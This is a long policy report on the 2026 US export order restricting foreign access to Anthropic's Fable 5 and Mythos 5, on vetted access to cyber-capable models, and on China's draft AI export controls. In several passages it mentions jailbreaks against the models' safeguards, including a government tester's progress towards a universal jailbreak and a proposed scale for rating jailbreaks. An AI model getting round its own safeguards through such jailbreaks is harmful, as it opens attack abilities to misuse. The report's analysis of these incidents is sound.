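### Can the two cited provisions reach everyone?

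Under 744.22, BIS may tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for fearing diversion. But it calls it "without precedent" to impose a worldwide requirement on those grounds, covering every foreign person whatever their country or purpose.

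A government could defend the order's breadth by arguing that diversion rarely starts in the country that benefits. Resellers and foreign subsidiaries had been supplying excluded Chinese users for years, and a rule that named only China and Russia would have left those routes open. Tom's Hardware also mentioned a report that a Chinese group had already gained access to the model. But the regulation depends on a link to particular military-intelligence users, and nobody has explained what links them to a school in Norway or to Anthropic's Canadian staff. If a general possibility of resale were enough, Commerce could use the regulation to control the export of almost anything to anywhere, and the regulation's list of countries would have no purpose.

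The emerging-technology provision gives Commerce a stronger legal basis for using a letter. It allows interim controls and lists informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example, so Congress clearly expected letters. But the provision applies only to technology that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational and essential to national security. The Act requires that identification to involve several agencies and public notice.

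Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. An interim control would be of little use if it had to wait months for public comment. But the more natural reading of the provision seems to be that a letter replaces only the published regulation and still requires the identification that comes before it. On that reading, Commerce could have acted by letter only after completing the identification, which it apparently skipped.

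Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software in 15 CFR 734.7. Harvard Law Review calls it a "plausible out" because Fable 5 was a commercial product that Anthropic had released to the public. But Anthropic gave the public access to the model without publishing the model itself. Software also counts as published only if people may pass it on freely, and Anthropic's terms forbid resale and exclude whole countries.

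The exclusion could still cause a problem for Commerce. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving its technology, then Anthropic arguably published that technology when it made the model public on June 9. If using the model does not amount to receiving its technology, there was no export. The argument does not work for Mythos 5, because only a small group of partners had access to it.

Commentators' assessments ranged from "facially plausible" (Rozenshtein, before the letter became public) to "novel and uncertain" (Harvard Law Review). The second fits better now that the letter's two grounds are known, because Commerce had a reasonable claim to control the weights but used that claim to stop people from using a service.

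Mayer Brown suggests a more regular alternative, in which BIS would first work out which technical features make a model dangerous and then publish a control in its temporary category for newly restricted items. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. But a published control would not settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion, which had employees in Canada, said the order had cut it off from a model it had a contractual right to use. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's main claim, that the order exceeded both the Export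 Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law that supports US sanctions.

Legion had to make such a broad argument because the Export Control Reform Act shields most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably and followed the proper procedure. A customer has a better chance if it can show that the department had no power to act at all. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under the emergency-powers law. The Export Control Reform Act has no such protection, so this argument would help only if the government relied on the emergency-powers law.

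The company dropped the case in July, after access to the models had returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat of disruption until policymakers set clear rules, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. That was probably the faster way to restore access, but it left the government's legal theory untested.

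### Congress's questions and its unfinished bill

On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) gives the full text. The members asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order.

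Testifying in July, Kessler answered a few of these questions, such as the one about interagency review, but not the one about comparable models. Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler told another member that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path for releasing new models.

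That path comes from an executive order Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kessler's remark makes the invitation harder to decline, as does Lutnick's post announcing Fable's return. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

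The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise), was already before Congress at the time of the June order. It would let Commerce extend existing controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology if that use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. Opponents of the order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce did not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

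The House text is broad enough that it might cover the use of a hosted model like Fable 5. The Senate text, as PolicyRisk describes it, applies when people linked to a few named countries rent cloud infrastructure from abroad to reach items on the control list. Fable 5 was not on the list, its customers used a finished service rather than renting servers, and most of them had no link to those countries. The Senate version would therefore not have authorised the June order, even if it had been law.

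The bill was still waiting in the Senate on June 25, according to *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. In November BIS restricted remote access to chips without the bill, through a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre. A shipment of chips abroad is plainly an export, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is one. The same approach would not work for Fable 5 on American servers, because nothing that BIS could license crosses a border.

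### What Anthropic undertook

Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists Anthropic's commitments to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

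Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
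- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this was not new. The more useful proposal may be a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued about these specific measures rather than whether the flaw was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon",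 though they would still have mistrusted each other.

### Amodei's own call for a power to block models

Rozenshtein notes that days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of frontier models that outside assessors judged unacceptably risky. His objection to the order can therefore seem inconsistent. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's reaction was "very much at odds" with its image as a safety-minded company.

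The order differed from Amodei's proposal in several ways. He wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic's statement of June 12 called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical ...". Commerce sent a confidential letter to one company and did not give its evidence. Amazon's report was a kind of third-party assessment, but Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells its models. No independent body published a finding of unacceptable risk.

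The order restricted access by citizenship, which is not really the same as blocking an unsafe model. A model too dangerous to release is dangerous in anyone's hands, since an American criminal can attack a hospital's computers as easily as a foreign one. Lutnick's letter left Americans in the United States legally free to keep using Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Someone could support a power to block unsafe models and still oppose restricting access by citizenship.

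Anthropic's position on the substance of the order is more awkward. Besides objecting to the procedure, it rejected the government's conclusion and warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Any company whose product a regulator had blocked would be tempted to say something similar. A power to block models is worth having only if it sometimes binds a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, so Amodei's proposal commits Anthropic to accepting some decisions it thinks are wrong.

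Anthropic's position may also commit the company to accepting some fast orders. If a jailbreak did give the public Mythos-level hacking abilities, a process with outside assessors and a right of reply could take longer than attackers needed. A workable law would probably let the government suspend a model first, then require it to justify the suspension within days to someone able to overrule it. Anthropic's complaint in June would then have been about the lack of that prompt justification and review, so its two positions are consistent on this point.

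## Which foreign institutions get the restricted cyber models

The order of June 12 barred foreigners from Mythos 5, but very few people could already use that model. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only through vetted access, meaning release to named or approved organisations. It therefore has to decide which foreign banks, power companies and governments may use one of the best tools available to search their software for flaws, and the US government has had a say in the choice.

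### Why defenders get these models first

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

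Knowledge of such a flaw helps both defenders, who can repair it, and attackers, who can use it to break in. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The programmer Willison, who was not given access, accepted the delay as "a reasonable trade-off".

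Foreign organisations benefit from this head start even if they never use the model. When an American company fixes a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Lisbon can install the same update as one in Boston. But an American company has little reason to examine software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system. The people who run that software need access to the model themselves, or must find someone with access to check it for them.

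Each added recipient also increases the risk of a leak. Because Anthropic hosts the model, a leak is more likely to come from an intruder or a dishonest employee using a recipient's account than from a stolen copy. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of such an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident among 50 recipients would be 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Among 200 recipients it would be about 63%. The 0.5% is invented, but at any plausible rate a developer that admits hundreds of organisations should expect some misuse and be ready to detect it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

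Among allies, an organisation's country is a poor guide to whether it will lose control of its account. A Danish grid operator is not obviously more likely to do so than an American one, although an American developer may find it harder to check a foreign organisation's staff or take the organisation to court.

### Project Glasswing's members

Anthropic calls its programme for these defenders Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners it named all have their headquarters in the United States. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free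 usage.

In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the group, for a total of around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials worried about security and computing power. The Decoder reported that David Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and that more users could limit the government's access. The National Security Agency was already using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

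The worry about computing power, which was separate from the worry about leaks, was a reason to give the US government priority over all other users. It applied equally to American and foreign hospitals.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly twice as many as it had proposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had spent several weeks working with the US government, among others, before the expansion. The White House's objection therefore seems to have delayed the new organisations' access by about a month but did not reduce their number.

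The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) reported that India was among them.

Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours large countries and companies that sell to many countries, even though nationality is not a criterion. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so even a severe attack on its health records could not affect 100 million.

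### The exemption for trusted partners

Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 from June 9, three days before the Commerce Department's order ended their access. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, he exempted organisations listed in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and organisations, among them many of the largest American corporations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

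Anthropic described them as "US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". Going by that description, Glasswing's members abroad had to wait until Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so some of those members may have been able to return to that older model in the meantime.

The exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's citizenship. A French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but one doing the same job at a French bank could not. The exemption apparently applied even at the American bank's Paris branch, since the wording quoted by Axios covers exports as well as releases inside the United States. This rule sensibly spares American companies from sorting their staff by citizenship, but it is weaker as a judgement about risk, because both engineers might be equally trustworthy and both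 banks equally secure.

Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not publish the annex or the criteria for inclusion. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, quoted by The News International. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also kept the right to adjust the scope of the licence requirements if circumstances changed, so a listed organisation could still lose its access.

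### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up the voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release. The order followed officials' unease about Mythos, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*, and an earlier draft had set the preview period at 90 days instead of 30. OpenAI soon agreed to take part, and George Osborne, who heads its work with foreign countries, said it was "quite right" for democratic governments to have a big role in how the technology is used.

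GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next family of models, was an early test of the process, whose standards officials and companies were still working out. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI for a phased release. OpenAI told senior officials what it planned. Lutnick then called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had approved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. Altman told his staff that officials would approve each customer individually until the wider launch.

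OpenAI released the models to a small group on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. OpenAI's public statement was milder than Altman's memo. The company acknowledged that the government had requested the limit and said it had shared the partners' identities with officials, but it did not say that officials had approved each partner.

In the same statement, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*, OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and "global partners" who need them. OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman added on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

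The preview ended in July. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

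The official was right about the text of the executive order. But OpenAI was negotiating with the same commerce secretary who had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a company in that position would be reckless to refuse a request. Voluntary participation also let the government influence decisions about individual customers without publishing criteria that a rejected customer could challenge, which a formal rule would not have allowed. Foreign companies were worse off than American ones because they could not ask a member of Congress to take up their case.

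It is unclear what danger the GPT-5.6 preview was meant to contain. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. An incremental-risk approach depends on whether the model gives an adversary abilities not already available elsewhere, while a capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. OpenAI limited all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Terra, which performed about as well as the already public GPT-5.5 at half the price. An incremental-risk approach gives little reason to hold back Terra.

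Hoefer's best argument for the broader approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument supports a short delay for a model as new as Sol, the most powerful of the three. Hoefer also notes that the government already tests frontier models but has no published standard linking a test result to a particular restriction.

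### What other governments received

The European Union spent months negotiating for access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic promised Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on September 10 that ENISA had the model and was testing it. That was three months after the first partners got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

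Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that access let European officials examine the model themselves instead of relying on its developer's assessments. The delay made that examination less valuable because the agency was studying a model that already had a successor. The reason for the delay is not public. It could have been Anthropic's security checks, consultation with Washington or the EU's own procedures.

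ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, according to a Commission spokesman cited in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's general model, though, and the company has a separate one for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, so this is not quite the same concession as Anthropic's.

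Britain got access earlier, but for the narrower purpose of testing safeguards rather than protecting its hospitals or power stations. Its AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, before the June launch. In a brief testing window, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which outside testers hired by Anthropic had failed to find. In return for access, Britain could show Anthropic weaknesses that others had missed.

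India's inclusion in the June expansion means that at least one organisation there could join Glasswing, but not necessarily that the Indian government has access.

Countries without a special arrangement could use a commercial product. On August 21 Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and said that security companies would soon offer the model in their own products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Claude Security scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, which a human expert must approve. Anthropic also launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber-response team, described these options in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. A company in Bangkok or Munich that paid for Claude's enterprise plan could presumably use Mythos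 5 to scan its code about three weeks before the Commission announced ENISA's access.

### Who may apply for Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on October 6, it began taking applications instead of selecting participants by invitation. The programme now covers Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, without some of the safeguards that block security work. The table summarises the three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

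| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
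| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Role of the US government | None stated | None stated | Reviews applications with Anthropic |

Foreign organisations can qualify for the programme. Its rules set no condition of country or nationality, and they accept foreign credentials, such as accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme for security testers. A government's own testing team may also apply, and the government need not be American. But Anthropic's general usage policy also applies, so the programme excludes companies under Chinese control and applicants in unsupported countries. For example, a Danish power company may apply for Mythos 5.2, but Volvo Cars may not, because its majority owner is Chinese.

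The US government keeps a formal role at the top level, Specialized Access, where it reviews applications with Anthropic. A team that tests a European power grid might apply if Red Team Access blocked some of its work. It would have to explain which activities it cannot carry out and show that it has permission to attack the system, so American officials would presumably learn something about the grid's weak points. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, so few foreign organisations should have to apply for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to the top level.

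Since November 30, verified US public-sector teams have had an additional way to use Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's separate cloud region for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

OpenAI also divides its models into a general version and a security version. In a comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The two companies' models faced different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which is better. Foreign defenders seem to have more than one possible supplier, though both are American.

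Vetting will matter less if someone publishes a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic forecast that many such models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. The company also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the best available tools, far more than it could review one by one with the US government.

### The argument about dependence

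Critics in allied countries see a strategic weakness in relying on tools that an American company can withhold and the American government can cut off. Events in 2026 gave them good evidence. Foreign users lost Mythos 5 for 18 days because of a flaw reported in the safeguards of a different version. When the American government relented, it let American organisations back in first. The EU, which regulates these companies, waited three months for a model that Anthropic had promised it.

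Institutions that depend on these models also have to share secrets. When a team uses a model to search its own software for flaws, the code and the findings pass through a service that normally keeps the data for 30 days. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, a foreign ministry may reasonably hesitate to send a list of its weaknesses to a company subject to US law.

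Using a weaker domestic model could be worse, though. If attackers have a tool as good as Mythos and defenders do not, the attackers will find flaws that the defenders miss. An 18-day interruption is also less serious for this work than for a payment system, because a team can usually postpone a search for old flaws by a few weeks. It is a bigger problem if the team is responding to an attack.

Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, connects access to frontier AI with whether institutions have the capacity to use it. Anthropic's experience supports this connection. By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A government with full access to Mythos but few security engineers would mostly find flaws it couldn't repair. Hiring engineers would help whichever country's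 model the government used, and would cost far less than training its own model.

Governments have so far done less than the argument would suggest. The EU presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity on July 7, a week after the controls on Mythos 5 ended. The plan was mostly recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). ENISA's concrete gain in the following months was permission to test another American model. The Thai agency explained how to get American tools, and the foreign organisations that joined Glasswing began using one.

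None of these steps moved a contract or a budget to a supplier outside the United States. MGX and the French developer Mistral are planning a computing project in France that could eventually reduce Europe's dependence, but the partners first announced it in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it did not begin as a response to these events. A few months is too short to judge whether governments will pay for alternatives, since training a competitive model takes years of investment in chips, power and staff.

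## China's limits on foreign access to its models

Organisations that do not want to depend on an American supplier can download a capable model from China. In October 2026, however, the Chinese government proposed widening its controls on which AI technologies companies may export.

### Foreign demand for Chinese models

Chinese developers have won foreign users largely with cheap open-weight models. Because anyone can run the weights, several hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price. A developer may earn nothing when someone else runs its model. It makes money from its own API, cloud services, and customers who pay to have a model installed and maintained.

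The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in April that Chinese open-source language models had more than 10 billion downloads. That exceeds the world's population, so it is a poor guide to the number of users. Figures for actual use are more informative. In one week in June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this use, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They acknowledged that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, but called reliance on them a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring the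 models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

If Airbnb runs a downloaded Chinese model on American servers, Beijing cannot switch the model off. The more plausible risks are hidden faults in the model and loss of access to later versions. A company that has built its products around one family of models will want the next version, and Beijing could block its release.

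The US order against Anthropic in June gave Chinese developers a selling point. Fortune reported that shares in the company behind Z.ai rose by more than 30% the following Monday, after it released its open model GLM-5.2. The company wrote that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in "a different path". This is a fair claim about weights that people have already downloaded, but Z.ai could not promise the same for its future models. Within weeks, Reuters named it among the companies discussing limits on foreign access with the Chinese authorities.

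### Manus and the reported talks

China had already blocked a foreign purchase of a company with Chinese roots. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, which makes an AI agent, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus's founders had started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it.

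Beijing claimed a say over a Singapore company in this case because its technology and founders came from China. Anthropic also considers more than where a company is based, and refuses a Singapore company if its owners are Chinese. A start-up with Chinese origins can therefore face restrictions from both sides.

In July, Reuters cited sources as saying that the Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes two further proposals, also based on what sources told Reuters. One would have barred the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from producing advanced chips designed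 by Chinese companies such as Huawei. The other would have tightened oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly of companies that develop AI agents, such as Manus.

Chinese officials have since confirmed that they consulted companies, but not that they discussed cutting off foreign users. The fullest report comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, in an article that 上游新闻 republished as *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). According to the article, the work began in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers who took part said officials had kept adjusting the technical criteria and the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

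The published draft is milder than the reported proposals. It adds no limits on foreign access through APIs, and it allows an automatic licence for sending chip designs abroad for manufacture. Officials may have dropped the stricter ideas after companies objected, as the lawyers' account suggests, or the ideas may never have had much support.

Developers kept publishing models in the meantime. On July 27, Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3, which had ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end web coding. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release, according to Jamestown's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

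### What the draft covers

China already had a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Exporting a technology means moving it from China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They may freely export other technologies but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

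China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has included AI since August 2020. Three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the commerce ministry restricted exports of technology for AI interfaces and personalised recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The timing suggests that the ministry wanted a say in any sale of TikTok. A revision in July 2025 added battery technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.

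On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed limiting exports of 40 more technologies (Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table gives the main examples from Yuyuan Tantian, the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters, and 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

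| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data" | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Agents above a certain level of performance | Restricted |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

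"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law. Core data is the more sensitive and includes data that relates to national security or the foundations of the economy. The controls cover any model trained on either kind, regardless of the model's size. The list also includes the design of AI chips and the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

Other entries are numerical thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian mentions training with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and performance among the world's top ten, but does not explain how these combine. The Biden administration chose the same computing figure for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. A model could fall out of the top ten without changing, because competitors improved. Someone would also have to decide which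 ranking counts, since a model can come first on one test and fifteenth on another.

### One model, several routes abroad

Whether a developer in China needs permission to share a new, unpublished model in the restricted category depends on how foreigners would get it. According to the ministry, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How foreigners get the model | Once the draft takes effect | Registration in the meantime |
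|---|---|---|
| Through an API, with the model on servers in China | No licence | Apparently not |
| As open weights that anyone can download | Automatic licence | Yes |
| Installed on the servers of a bank in Jakarta | Ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse | Yes |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available | Probably, if a foreign subsidiary receives rights to the model |

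In the first case, the weights stay in China. The ministry also puts websites, apps and online software outside the controls, along with small versions of a model that run on a user's own device.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is outside the catalogue, so nobody needs permission to pass on an openly released DeepSeek model. Publishing a restricted model for the first time is still an export. The ministry would give it an automatic licence, which in practice lets a company export as soon as it has reported the plan, so officials would learn about a release before it happened.

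Only the third case clearly needs an ordinary licence. It matters most to banks, hospitals and governments that want a private copy of a model because they will not send their data to China. But the developer could instead publish the weights under the automatic licence, and these customers could then download and install the model themselves. The ordinary licence therefore mainly affects models that developers want to keep private and sell.

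This makes it easier to publish a model for anyone to download than to sell one copy to a bank. That makes more sense as industrial policy than as a safeguard against misuse, since the ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development, and closed models contain technology that competitors cannot yet inspect. As a safeguard it is backwards, because criminals and foreign armies can get a published model as easily as a bank can.

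### Registration now, licences later

Only the registration duty has taken effect, although some headlines suggested otherwise, including *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Since October 16, companies have had to register on a ministry website before they export any technology on the draft list. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other situations by sending a notice.

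The change-of-control provision would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology was still in China. Trade lawyer Ting Peng said the duty could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so cautious ones will probably register more than they need to.

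The form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the export. These suit a sale to one customer better than an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price. Nevertheless, by October 22, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone on to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Both had foreign users long before that, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration did not open a new market to them. The registrations show that the interim procedure can be quick for well-known companies. They do not show how the ministry will treat an application for an ordinary licence.

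The public could comment until November 15. The ministries set no date for the final list, and the registration duty lasts until it takes effect. Several points matter to foreign customers:

- The ministry exempted API access to *restricted* models. It did not say whether a company may offer foreigners a *prohibited* model the same way. No weights would cross the border, so its general test suggests yes, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.
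- Automatic licences are available for overseas deployment where the risk is "relatively controllable". The ministry gave a company's own cloud as an example. It did not say whether servers rented from Amazon or Microsoft would qualify.
- The ministry has not explained when, if ever, it could refuse or delay an automatic licence. A customer planning to build on a future open model would want to know this most of all.

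Companies are now asking for clearer operating instructions, according to the lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian.

### Security, revenue and influence

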